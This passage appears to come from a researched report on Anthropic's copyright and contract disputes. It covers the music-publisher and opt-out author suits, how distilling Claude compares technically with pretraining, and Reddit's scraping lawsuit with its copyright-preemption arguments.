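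Lee also dismissed claims that Anthropic was responsible for infringement by Claude's users, but she let the publishers' revised claims proceed that October. According to Law360's *Music Publishers Can Pursue Copyright Suit Against Anthropic* (2025), she found it plausible that Anthropic knew people were using Claude to produce song lyrics. She decided only that the allegations were sufficient, so the publishers still had to prove them.

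By then the publishers had learned from Alsup's rulings that Anthropic had torrented pirated books. They asked to add this to their case, but Lee refused, according to PayAuthors' *Judge denies music publishers' request to add BitTorrent claims* (2026). So on 28 January 2026 they filed a second suit, naming Amodei and Mann as defendants alongside the company. Bloomberg Law's *Music Publishers File Fresh Anthropic AI Suit With Piracy Claim* (2026) reported the filing the next day.

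The second suit covers 20,517 works. At the maximum of $150,000 each, damages would be about $3.1 billion, which is probably where the note's figure came from. To get that much, the publishers would have to win on every work and persuade a jury to award the maximum each time. The alleged torrenting involved Library Genesis and the Pirate Library Mirror, two of the collections at issue in *Bartz*. The second suit is therefore partly about the same downloads, although the owners and the works are different.

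On 4 November 2026 Lee ruled for Anthropic, at least for now. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that she dismissed the publishers' claims over more than 20,000 songs but allowed them to amend their complaint. The defendants had asked her to dismiss only parts of the suit, so the ruling does not necessarily mean that all of it failed. PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting* (2026) describes two partial motions, filed in August. Anthropic challenged the part of the infringement claim that rests on Claude's answers, arguing that the complaint gave no example of an answer that reproduced any of the 20,517 works. It also challenged a claim that it had removed copyright management information, such as the names of a work's author and owner. Anthropic did not ask Lee to dismiss the torrenting claim.

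Amodei's motion was also narrow. He argued that the publishers had not alleged that he personally copied anything. They replied that a chief executive is directly liable for copying he authorises, and alleged that he had told employees to torrent from the two libraries. According to Music Business Worldwide, he did not challenge a separate claim that he had contributed to infringement by others. If Lee granted only what the defendants had requested, the torrenting claim against Anthropic and the contributory claim against Amodei survived. Either way, a dismissal with permission to amend means the publishers had not yet stated an adequate claim, so it doesn't clear Anthropic of downloading the songs.

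The first suit is further along and could test Alsup's view of training. Lee set a hearing for 21 October on both sides' requests for judgment without a trial, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* describes a daylong hearing at which she seemed receptive to Anthropic and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics produced by AI might be fair use. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at another hearing she called the company's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about which kinds of output were at issue. Claude's output matters much more here than it did in *Bartz*, where the plaintiffs did not allege that users ever received infringing text. Alsup said such an allegation would make it a different case. Lee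 sits on the same court as Alsup and does not have to follow his ruling.

Other music companies have since brought similar claims. BMG sued in March 2026 over 493 compositions. In October Anthropic asked Lee to dismiss part of that case, including the claim about lyrics produced by newer Claude models. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026) gives a hearing date of 24 February 2027. Units of Sony Music and Warner Music sued in late August. Their suit is much broader, alleging unlawful training on "tens of thousands" of compositions, according to Axios' *Sony, Warner sue Anthropic, alleging "blatant theft" of intellectual property* (2026). They too named Amodei and Mann, and accused them of a "brazen campaign" of torrenting, scraping and downloading. Law360's *Music Co. Accuses Anthropic Of Training Claude On Catalog* summarises a further complaint,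 which alleges that Anthropic pirated songs from the internet.

None of the music companies has proved its claims at trial. The evidence in *Bartz* makes the torrenting allegations more believable, because it established that Anthropic downloaded from these libraries. But each company still has to show that the downloads included works it owns.

### The authors who refused the settlement

About 100 authors and publishers who opted out of the *Bartz* settlement have brought their own lawsuits, which the court has combined. They include the Mexican novelist Laura Esquivel, one of two people whom Martínez-Olguín allowed to opt out late. The plaintiffs gave up about $3,000 per work for the chance to win far more and to have a jury decide whether Anthropic broke the law.

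Anthropic wants to end these suits before that can happen. According to Law360's *Anthropic Says Authors' New AI Copyright Claims Fall Flat*, the company argues that the authors sued too late, because copyright owners have three years to sue. Anthropic downloaded the last of the big collections in July 2022, so the argument is strong if the three years began with the download. But courts often count from when the owner discovered the infringement or should have. The opt-out authors could point out that even the music publishers, who were already suing Anthropic, said they learned of the torrenting only from Alsup's rulings in 2025.

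The opt-out suits are unlikely to make Musk's "multi-billion" figure true. Even $150,000 for each of the 1,802 works that owners withdrew from the settlement would come to about $270 million. The music suits cover far more works and could cost Anthropic billions, but only if the publishers win or Anthropic settles with them too.

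## Is training on another model's answers the same process as training on scraped text?

Stephen Pimentel bases his version of the hypocrisy charge on the claim that distillation is "closely analogous" to pretraining. He is right about the simplest use of Claude's answers, because training on them involves the same calculation as training on web pages. But unlike web pages, Claude's answers are written at the developer's request, and some of what Anthropic described did not involve imitating Claude's text.

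### The calculation in pretraining

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. In pretraining, a number called the loss measures how badly the model predicted the token that actually comes next:

loss = −ln p(actual next token)

Here p is the probability the model gave to that token, and ln is the natural logarithm. The loss is zero if p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss.

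Suppose a web page contains the sentence "She poured the tea into the cup", and only "cup", "mug" and "bowl" could come last. The model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The page has "cup", so the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. Training then adjusts the model to make "cup" more likely and the other two less likely. The page doesn't show that "mug" would also have been reasonable, or a better guess than "bowl".

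### The calculation in classic distillation

Distillation in its classic form supplies that missing information. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a small student to match all the probabilities that a larger teacher assigned, including those for wrong answers. A system that recognises images might see only a tiny chance that a picture of a BMW shows a garbage truck, but it will still think a garbage truck far more likely than a carrot. These small probabilities show the student which things the teacher treats as similar. The loss becomes:

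loss = −Σ q(token) × ln p(token)

The student's loss is −Σ q ln p, where q is the teacher's probability for each token, p is the student's, and Σ means adding up the results for every token in the vocabulary. If the teacher gives "cup", "mug" and "bowl" probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the loss is 0.7 × 0.693 + 0.2 × 1.204 + 0.1 × 1.609, or about 0.89.

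| | cup | mug | bowl | Student's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's probabilities | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | |
| Target from the web page | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Target from the teacher's probabilities | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.89 |

Even a student that matched the teacher exactly would have a loss of 0.80, because the teacher splits its probability among several words, so the higher number doesn't mean the student did worse against the teacher. Training on the web page pushes the student's probability for "cup" towards 1, while training on the teacher's probabilities pushes it towards 0.7, with "mug" twice as likely as "bowl".

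A student can learn from these probabilities about things missing from its own training examples. In one experiment, Hinton and his co-authors removed every handwritten 3 from the images they used to train a student. After they corrected its tendency to underestimate how often 3s occur, it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in a test. *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (Behrens and Zdeborová, 2025) found that a student can even learn random data that its teacher had memorised but the student had never seen.

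### What a Claude customer can do

Claude's customers can't use the classic distillation method because they never see the model's token probabilities. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which compares commercial APIs, reports that Claude has never supplied them. Google supplied them for up to 20 candidate tokens with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but stopped with Gemini 3.0 Pro.

A customer who has only text can still use a method that Kim and Rush developed for translation software in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016). They trained a teacher, had it translate the training sentences, and trained a student on its translations. They described the last step as "identical" to ordinary next-word training, except that the teacher had written the data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a university textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, makes the same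 point about commercial APIs, where the distillation loss reduces to the ordinary one if only text is available. If Claude writes "cup", the student's target is 1, 0 and 0, and its loss is 0.69, just as for the web page.

The teacher's probabilities still affect the text. If a customer asked Claude to finish the sentence many times, and Claude chose each word with the teacher's probability from the example, the student's losses would average 0.89. Repeating this for every token of a long answer would be far too expensive, so training on text gives the student a noisy version of what it would learn directly from the full probabilities. Pretraining has the same limitation, because each page records one writer's choice of words and the model needs many pages to learn how often people choose one word over another.

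*SODA* (2026) describes training on the teacher's text as the dominant approach when the teacher is a closed model such as Claude. The training program usually computes the loss only on the answer, not on the customer's request, whereas in pretraining it typically computes the loss on every token of a page. This technical difference has no obvious moral importance.

The critics are therefore right that the training process is the same in this case, and Anthropic can't answer them by claiming that distillation is an unusually invasive way of learning from text. But this does not settle whether either side needed permission, because a developer would use the same loss function on a licensed novel, a pirated one or an essay by its own staff. Critics still need to argue that taking Claude's answers and taking people's writing are alike in morally relevant ways.

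### Text made to order

A scraper collects pages that people wrote for their own purposes, while a company distilling Claude chooses the questions Claude answers. The company can ask for a thousand variations on a problem its own model gets wrong, request the steps missing from an explanation, and skip subjects its model already handles well.

Developers also select what they scrape or scan, as Anthropic did with its books, but they can only choose among texts that already exist. If Anthropic's account is right, MiniMax could write its own programming tasks, give them to Claude and collect the results. This matters especially for training agents. Van Duijn and colleagues explain that an agent's training data has to include a whole sequence of decisions, uses of software and the software's responses. People rarely publish such detailed records of their work.

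Claude's answers also reflect Anthropic's training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning. A student model can imitate the results without repeating all the trial and error that produced them. A good textbook also condenses years of someone's work, so this does not make copying Claude worse than copying an author. But Claude's later training does make its answers unusually convenient to train on, because they already have the form the student needs to produce, with a request followed by a useful response.

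Claude's answers reveal less about how it reached them. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's technical documentation, customers see at most a summary of Claude's reasoning, written by a different model. Several recent Claude models may also refuse to set out their internal reasoning in an answer. DeepSeek allegedly had Claude write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already been given. This would yield a plausible explanation, which may differ from the process that produced the answer. A model trained on that explanation can still learn from it, much as a model trained on a published proof learns from the argument without seeing the mathematician's failed attempts.

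In some distillation, Claude supplies tasks for the student model to practice on instead of answers to imitate. Anthropic said that companies also used Claude to generate the tens of thousands of unique tasks that reinforcement learning needs. The student attempts each task itself and learns from its score, and the developer can reuse the tasks many times.

### Claude as a grader

The comparison with scraping is weakest when Claude grades another model's answers for reinforcement learning. The other model writes all the text it learns to produce, and Claude only scores it. The model is therefore not trained to predict Claude's next word, as it would be trained to predict the next word of scraped text.

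Van Duijn and colleagues count sending a new model's answers to Claude for grading as distillation, since the signal comes from a teacher model. Scraping has no real counterpart to this. A scraped forum may show how many people liked a post, but those votes can't be used directly to rate an answer that a new model has just written. A developer could use the votes to train its own grader, but that would take further work.

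DeepSeek may not have used Claude this way on a large scale. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought the grading requests looked like an experiment. He considered it extremely unlikely that DeepSeek used them in a live reinforcement learning run, because its access was spread across so many accounts. DeepSeek could still have saved the grades and used them later, for instance to choose which of its model's answers to train on.

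### How much text was involved?

Anthropic counted exchanges rather than tokens, so comparing the campaigns with pretraining requires an assumption about their length. At 2,000 tokens each, the 16 million exchanges in the February accusation would total 32 billion tokens. Developers pretrain leading models on trillions of tokens, and 32 billion is about 0.3 per cent of ten trillion. Long programming sessions could make the true average much higher, but even at 10,000 tokens per exchange the share would be only 1.6 per cent. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would total 300 million tokens at 2,000 tokens each. Lambert wrote that this many samples was "only scratching the surface".

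The pirated books probably contained more text than all three companies' exchanges combined. At an assumed 100,000 tokens each, seven million copies would contain 700 billion tokens, more than twenty times the estimate for the exchanges. However, many of the copies were duplicates, and Anthropic trained on only some of them.

These figures compare the amount of text, but a small set of answers can have a large effect. Pretraining has usually already taught the student grammar, common facts and several programming languages, so the answers only have to change how it uses what it has learned. Bouchard (2026) gives the example of Alpaca, which Stanford researchers released in March 2023. They generated 52,000 examples through OpenAI's API and trained an existing model on them, for about $600 in total. Bouchard reports that Alpaca performed similarly to ChatGPT on many tasks.

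Quality can also compensate for quantity. Van Duijn and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that strict filtering of training text can matter more than its volume. A company that chooses its questions carefully and discards poor answers may get more from a billion tokens of answers than from a much larger scrape. But the most capable model isn't always the best teacher. The textbook also describes experiments in which small student models learned more from a weaker model's short reasoning than from a leading model's long, elaborate reasoning.

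### Books that models have memorised

Training a model to predict the next token can leave it able to reproduce passages word for word. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8 per cent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, nearly word for word, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from xAI's Grok 3, and 4 per cent from OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

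Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced almost all of a second book still in copyright and two that were out of copyright. Those were the extreme cases. The researchers tested eleven books in copyright, and most of their experiments recovered 10 per cent or less. They mainly chose books that another model was known to have heavily memorised, so results for an average book would probably differ. They also used different settings for each model, so the percentages can't be used to rank the companies.

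This study gives direct evidence that a Claude model had memorised some books almost completely. Judge Alsup had only assumed such memorisation in *Bartz*. The study also weakens any claim that pretraining extracts only general patterns from text, not the author's wording.

### Does a student inherit the teacher's memorised text?

A student could in principle pick up such passages from its teacher. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (Borkar, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens. The researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter teacher on a million web passages, then compared a 1.4-billion-parameter student that learned from the teacher's probabilities with a model of the same size that learned from the passages directly. A model counted as having memorised a passage if, given 50 tokens of it, it produced the next 50 exactly.

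The teacher had memorised 0.33 per cent of the passages, the model trained directly on them 0.17 per cent, and the student 0.07 per cent. A second student, trained only on the teacher's text, also memorised 0.07 per cent. But it memorised 50 passages that the teacher had memorised and the directly trained model had not, compared with 18 for the first student. Text-only distillation, the kind available to Claude's customers, therefore passed on more of the memorisation specific to the teacher, though 50 passages in a million is very few.

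The researchers attribute the first student's low memorisation rate to the loss function. Ordinary training pushes a small model to be certain of words it can't predict well, so it memorises them, whereas training on a teacher's probabilities lets it stay uncertain. This can't explain why the text-only student memorised so little, because it was trained with the ordinary loss. The more likely reason is that the teacher usually continued a passage differently from the original, so the student seldom saw the original text.

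Other research suggests that distillation doesn't always filter out memorised text. Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, found that student translation models trained on a teacher's text memorised more of the original data than models trained on that data directly. Exact matches rose by 3.4 per cent, and a second measure of memorisation rose by 57 per cent. *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that students could reproduce a "non-trivial" amount of what their teachers had memorised from private data.

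The choice of prompts probably matters a great deal. Borkar and colleagues prompted their teacher model with the openings of passages from its own training data, which made it more likely to recite the rest. The campaigns Anthropic described mainly sought code, reasoning and the use of software tools, so few novels are likely to have reached the Chinese models that way.

### Skills, habits and wording

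Whether distillation passes on knowledge as well as skills can depend on the method. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) gave teacher models extra facts, extra skill at combining facts over several steps, or both. The student models learned to combine facts in ways they had not seen before, but acquired very few new facts. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempts and the teacher's probabilities are used to correct them, so a Claude customer couldn't copy the method exactly. When Tang and Yang switched to a loss equivalent to the classic distillation loss, the students learned the facts too. Training on a teacher's text approximates that classic loss, so a company distilling Claude could probably obtain knowledge as well as skill.

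Student models also pick up a teacher's habits. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, replaced the words in models' answers with their parts of speech, such as noun or verb, and compared the resulting patterns. They tested twelve models descended from students of DeepSeek's R1 model, ten of which had since been trained further without new answers from R1. The method still identified R1 as the teacher of all twelve, and correctly found no sign of it in the two models from which the students had been built. The students had kept R1's sentence structure, which is very different from copying its sentences.

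A student model can pick up its teacher's attitudes along with its abilities. In *Imprinting* (2026), students learned from either a teacher inclined to avoid harm or one more willing to accept it. They improved at the intended task and also moved towards their teacher's disposition. The effect appeared consistently when the teachers came from one model family and was weaker when they came from another.

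These habits can be mistaken for skill. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that a student can match its teacher's style while remaining less accurate, and that often only targeted tests reveal the difference, which is a reason for caution about Alpaca's apparent success. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) reports that the distilled models it tested learned to write at length like their teachers without reasoning in a more human way. They scored 0.34 on a measure of how well they matched human thinking, compared with 0.53 for the models they were built from.

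Imitation is less likely to be superficial in programming, a skill that MiniMax and Moonshot were both said to want. A developer can run the code in each of Claude's answers and train only on what works, with little reason to care how Claude phrases its explanations. The distilled models probably learned mainly Claude's skills, along with some of its habits and very little of its exact wording. Pretraining also mainly teaches skills, but it left Claude 3.7 Sonnet able to reproduce nearly all of a novel. The published evidence on copying expression is therefore more damaging to Anthropic than to the companies it accused, although the research on student models did not include theirs.

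## Did either side break terms it was bound by?

Training on Claude's answers and training on web pages can involve the same calculation, so Anthropic's defenders need another way to distinguish them, and the obvious one is contract. Customers must accept Anthropic's terms before using Claude, whereas anyone can read a public web page without agreeing to anything. If Anthropic's account is right, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did what those terms forbid, although a company that bought access from a reseller may never have agreed to them. But the discussion site Reddit says Anthropic broke a contract too, and Anthropic's legal argument in response could weaken its own terms.

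### Whom Anthropic's terms bind

Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using its services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". They also forbid reselling access without Anthropic's approval, and helping anyone else do these things. The first ban applies only to competing products, so a shop that used Claude's answers to train a small program for sorting its mail would probably not break it, while a company training a rival chatbot clearly would.

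A contract generally binds only the people who make it. Reddit's *Motion to Remand* (2025) quotes the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, as saying that a copyright is "a right against the world", while under a contract "strangers may do as they please". A company that opened its own Claude accounts accepted the terms and is bound by them even if it used a false name. A company that bought access from an independent reseller may be a stranger to the contract, but the reseller agreed to the terms and broke them by reselling.

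Anthropic could still pursue the reseller's customer by trying to prove that the reseller was the customer's agent, which would make the customer a party to the agreement. It could also sue for tortious interference with contract, a claim against an outsider who knowingly causes someone else to break an agreement. A Chinese developer could hardly deny knowing about the restrictions, because Anthropic openly refuses to sell Claude in China. MiniMax would be in the weakest position if, as Anthropic alleges, it ran its own reseller behind a shell company, because it would have arranged the agreement it was breaking. Anthropic announced no lawsuit with its accusation, so it has not had to prove any of this.

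A 2005 Ninth Circuit decision, *Altera v. Clear Logic*, suggests that an interference claim could work. Altera made programmable chips and licensed the software for programming them, on condition that customers used it only with Altera's chips. Clear Logic persuaded those customers to hand over files the software had produced, then used the files to make competing chips. The court let Altera sue because its claim concerned unauthorised use of "the software's end-product" rather than copying, which copyright covers. Claude's answers are also the output of a licensed product, and the Chinese companies allegedly used them to build rival products. Reddit has already cited *Altera* against Anthropic, which would itself want to cite the decision in a claim against a distiller.

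### Reddit's complaint

Reddit sued Anthropic in San Francisco Superior Court on 4 June 2025, more than eight months before Anthropic accused the Chinese companies. The complaint, quoted by Courthouse News, accused Anthropic of a kind of hypocrisy it called "corporate cognitive dissonance", saying that Anthropic's treatment of Reddit's users didn't match its public claims about honesty and privacy.

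Reddit's evidence that Anthropic used its posts comes largely from Anthropic's own research. In December 2021, Anthropic researchers, including Dario Amodei, published a paper on training models to recognise which of two responses people prefer. They used Reddit votes to label the examples, treating a comment thread as better if its last comment had more upvotes. Reddit says they prepared 1.1 million pairs this way and named more than fifty of its forums as having the best data. So Anthropic used Reddit users' votes to teach a model to grade responses, much as DeepSeek allegedly used Claude as a grader. Reddit also cites Claude's answer that it was trained on Reddit data, which is weaker evidence because models' answers about their training are often wrong.

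Reddit's user agreement forbids visitors to exploit its content commercially or to scrape it without written consent. Reddit sells that consent through licences, which Google and OpenAI have bought. The licences require them to delete any post that its author deletes, and Reddit automatically notifies them of deletions. Reddit says Anthropic refused to sign a similar licence, took the same material without paying, and has no way of honouring deletions.

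The complaint makes five claims under California law:

- breach of contract, for violating the user agreement
- unjust enrichment, for profiting from Reddit's platform without paying
- trespass to chattels, meaning interference with Reddit's property, in this case its servers
- tortious interference with Reddit's promises to its users about privacy
- unfair competition, which includes the allegation that Anthropic lied about having stopped

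According to The Decoder's *Reddit sues Anthropic for scraping site content to train Claude*, Reddit wants damages for lost licensing revenue. It also wants the court to make Anthropic delete every model and dataset containing Reddit content and stop selling any model trained on it. Anthropic told Fortune (2025) that it disagreed with the claims and would defend itself "vigorously".

Reddit says its lawsuit is about how Anthropic got users' posts. It doesn't claim to own the posts, and it did not sue for copyright infringement. As an analogy, it cites the difference between stealing books from a shop and training on books acquired lawfully. Alsup drew a similar distinction in *Bartz* after Reddit sued.

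### Fake accounts and Anthropic's crawler

A crawler is a program that visits web pages and copies them. Website owners can post a file called robots.txt, which lists the parts of a site that crawlers should leave alone. The file is only a request and doesn't technically block crawlers. Anthropic says publicly that it honours these requests. Reddit's user agreement forbids crawling that disregards the file, so anyone bound by the agreement has a contractual duty to obey robots.txt.

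In July 2024, after Reddit's chief executive complained about Anthropic, a company spokesperson said that Reddit had been "on our block list for web crawling since mid-May" and that Anthropic had not added any Reddit addresses to its crawler since then. Reddit says its logs show that Anthropic's bots returned more than 100,000 times in the following months. If so, Anthropic gave the public a false assurance about crawling Reddit.

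The logs may prove less than that. Ghaffary (2025), in *Reddit Sues Anthropic, Says AI Company Exploited User Data*, reports that Reddit alleged more than 100,000 attempts to access its data, but any attempt its servers refused would have yielded no posts. A count of visits doesn't show what the bots copied or whether Anthropic trained on it. Anthropic would still have to explain why its bots were visiting a site it said it had blocked.

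A crawler that obeys robots.txt may still ignore a site's written terms. In July 2024 Kyle Wiens, who runs the repair-guide site iFixit, complained that Anthropic's crawler had visited the site about a million times in a day, although iFixit's terms prohibited using its content to train AI. Wiens said the visits stopped after iFixit changed its robots.txt file. That supports Anthropic's claim to respect the file, at least in this instance, but it also suggests that the crawler ignored terms that Anthropic could have read.

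The deception Anthropic alleges is considerably worse than anything Reddit alleges. Anthropic would have refused to serve the Chinese companies under their own names, so they allegedly used fraudulent accounts, some paid for with stolen cards. Reddit also accuses Anthropic of getting around technical safeguards, but Reddit could tell from its own logs that the bots were Anthropic's, which suggests they were not well disguised, if at all.

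A false assurance that a crawler has stopped does a different kind of damage, because a website owner who believes it has no reason to take further precautions. Anthropic also asks for more trust than most companies do. Neither set of allegations has gone to trial. American security agencies have supported Anthropic's allegations, while Reddit's rest mainly on its own logs.

### Anthropic's argument that copyright law blocks the suit

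Anthropic first tried to move the case to federal court. In its notice of 3 July, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shifts Reddit’s AI Scraping Lawsuit to Federal Court* (2025), Anthropic argued that most of Reddit's claims were not "qualitatively different from rights protected by copyright". It excepted trespass to chattels and parts of the unfair competition claim.

The argument relies on preemption, the rule that federal copyright law displaces state-law claims that protect the same rights. Congress wanted one national copyright system, which states could undermine by creating their own versions under other names. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* sets out the two-part test. Copyright law preempts a state claim if the material is of a kind that copyright covers and the state right is equivalent to one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as the right to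 make copies. A claim survives if it requires proof of an extra element that changes its nature. A state law against copying novels without permission would be preempted, but a suit against an editor who had promised to keep a manuscript secret would probably survive, because the author would have to prove the promise.

Anthropic had good reasons to prefer a copyright case. Fair use is a defence to copyright infringement but not to breach of contract. Ten days before Anthropic filed its notice, Alsup had ruled that training Claude on books was fair use. Reddit would also find it hard to bring a copyright case, because its users own what they write. Vivek Jayaram, an intellectual property lawyer, said in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court* that state law gave Reddit "more levers to protect their data".

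### How Musk's company lost the same argument

Anthropic's notice relied on *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, a case that Musk's company X had lost. Bright Data scraped public posts from X and sold them. X sued for breach of its terms of service, which prohibited scraping, and brought several related claims. Judge Alsup, who later decided *Bartz*, dismissed the complaint in May 2024.

Alsup separated X's complaints about access to its computers from its complaints about copying and selling the posts. The access claims failed because X had not plausibly alleged that Bright Data had damaged its servers or deceived it, though X could try to fix those faults. The copying claims faced a more basic objection. X's users own their posts and give X only a non-exclusive licence, so X can use the posts but has no right to keep others from using them. If X could forbid scraping through its terms, it would gain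 a power to exclude others that copyright law had left with the users. It could also forbid fair use and restrict the copying of facts, which nobody can own. He wrote that X would be creating its own "private copyright system".

This is called conflict preemption, and it applies when enforcing a state claim would interfere with what Congress was trying to achieve. Under the two-part test, a judge asks instead whether the claim duplicates copyright. A contract claim can fail because of conflict preemption even if the person suing has to prove an extra element, such as a promise.

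Like X, Reddit runs a site full of posts that its users own, and it wants to charge companies that collect them in bulk. But Reddit has also promised its users that it will protect their privacy and let them delete what they wrote. It says that Anthropic's copying makes those promises harder to keep and that the extra traffic raises its costs. These allegations give Reddit a better answer to *Bright Data* than X had, although a court could still find that Reddit is mostly trying to protect its business of licensing posts.

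### What the courts have decided

The two companies tried mediation on 1 August 2025 without success, and Reddit asked the federal court to send the case back to state court. Reddit argued that *Bright Data* was irrelevant at that stage. Conflict preemption is an ordinary defence, which a state judge can consider, and it doesn't give a federal court the power to take over a case.

Judge Trina Thompson held a hearing in Reddit's scraping suit against Anthropic on 24 March 2026, a month after Anthropic complained that distillers had breached its terms. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Primed to Remand Reddit’s Anthropic AI Scraping Suit* (2026) reports that she pressed Anthropic's lawyer, Ragesh Tangri, on his argument that scraping is equivalent to copying. *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer agreed with her that Reddit's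 terms allow bots onto the site but prohibit scraping. He disputed that Anthropic had accepted those terms, calling Reddit's theory "an allegation of a bargain".

Thompson returned the case to state court in an order entered on 30 March. Anthropic met the first part of the test because she accepted that Reddit's content was the kind of material copyright covers. It failed the second because she found an extra element in every claim. For breach of contract, she pointed to the agreement's limits on methods of access and its protection of Reddit's servers, and for interference, to the privacy promises to users. Crowell & Moring's *State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted by Federal Copyright Act* (2026) quotes her conclusion that the alleged violations "go beyond merely copying Reddit's content without permission".

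Thompson also wrote that Anthropic and Reddit "are contractually bound by Reddit's User Agreement". She was deciding only which court should hear the case, so her statement doesn't settle whether Anthropic had made a contract. Rijo points out that her statements rest on Reddit's allegations, which Anthropic had not yet had to answer. Federal judges must also resolve any doubt against the party that moved the case, so Anthropic lost under a test that favoured Reddit.

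In state court, Anthropic filed a demurrer, a request to dismiss a complaint because it would fail even if the facts it alleges were true. MLex's *Reddit's data-scraping lawsuit against Anthropic preempted by copyright law, Anthropic argues* (2026) quotes Anthropic's claim that Reddit is asserting rights "equivalent to, but in conflict with" those that federal copyright law grants. The wording covers both kinds of preemption, so Anthropic could now make the *Bright Data* argument that Reddit had called irrelevant to the choice of court.

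Judge Harold Kahn heard the demurrer on 12 August. The Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026) says the two sides argued about preemption for nearly two hours. Miller's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit* (2026) reports that Kahn seemed receptive to Reddit's point about privacy but did not indicate how he would rule. No ruling appears to have become public by early December 2026. Even if Kahn rules for Reddit, it will still have to prove that Anthropic accepted the agreement and broke it.

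In another Reddit case, a judge treated similar claims differently. Reddit sued the AI search company Perplexity and the scraping company SerpApi in New York, alleging that they had taken its posts from Google's search results by bypassing SearchGuard, Google's barrier against scrapers. Mealey's *Judge* (2026) reports that the judge dismissed the unjust enrichment and unfair competition claims as preempted, although Thompson had found that claims with the same names survived against Anthropic. The judge did let Reddit pursue a claim under the federal law against bypassing technical protections. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) explains that the court treated SearchGuard as a control on access because it blocks people from reaching content but doesn't govern what they do with it afterwards.

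### Would a win over Reddit weaken Anthropic's own terms?

If Anthropic beat Reddit in court, the ruling could help a distiller challenge Anthropic's own terms, depending on why Anthropic won. Anthropic objects to Reddit suing it "for copying and training on user content". A distiller could make nearly the same objection if Anthropic sued, replacing "user content" with "Claude's answers". If Kahn accepted that a ban on copying text and training on it merely duplicates copyright, the distiller would have a strong argument that Anthropic's clause on competing models does too.

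Anthropic could reply that its clause limits the use of a paid service and leaves customers free to copy Claude's answers for most other purposes. *Altera* supports this reply, as does another Ninth Circuit decision, *MDY v. Blizzard*, in which the court held that copyright law did not preempt a video game company's contractual ban on bots. But Reddit also says that it restricts how visitors use its service, and Anthropic has argued that this isn't enough to save Reddit's claims from preemption. To defend its own clause, Anthropic would have to explain why copyright law preempts a limit on commercial scraping but not a limit on competitors.

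A ruling based on *Bright Data* might harm Anthropic less. Alsup was concerned about a company that used its terms to control public posts belonging to other people. Claude writes each answer for a particular customer, and the public can't read it unless that customer publishes it. But Anthropic's terms give the customer whatever rights Anthropic has in the answer, so Anthropic would also be restricting the use of text it doesn't own. If copyright doesn't protect the answer, a distiller could also argue that Anthropic was using a contract to restrict material that Congress had left free for anyone to use.

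The same uncertainty could also help Anthropic. The two-part test applies only to the kinds of work that copyright covers, and a court might decide that machine-written text isn't one of them. A distiller then couldn't use the test as a defence, and Anthropic's contract might be easier to enforce than Reddit's because Claude's answers have a weaker claim to copyright than people's posts. But Anthropic couldn't count on that result, because courts have sometimes treated material as covered under this test even when copyright doesn't protect it.

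If Anthropic lost before a California trial judge, the ruling wouldn't bind other courts, though a decision on appeal could. Anthropic could still sue for fraud, which requires proof of a lie as well as copying, and it could close accounts without going to court. The companies most likely to benefit from the ruling would be those that bought access under their own names and then trained on the answers.

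Anthropic's preemption argument in court, that Reddit's terms can't stop it from training on text, is awkward to combine with its public complaint that competitors wronged it by ignoring similar terms of its own. There is nothing improper about a defendant using the best argument available, and companies often rely on legal rules they wouldn't have chosen.

### The best case that the two contracts differ

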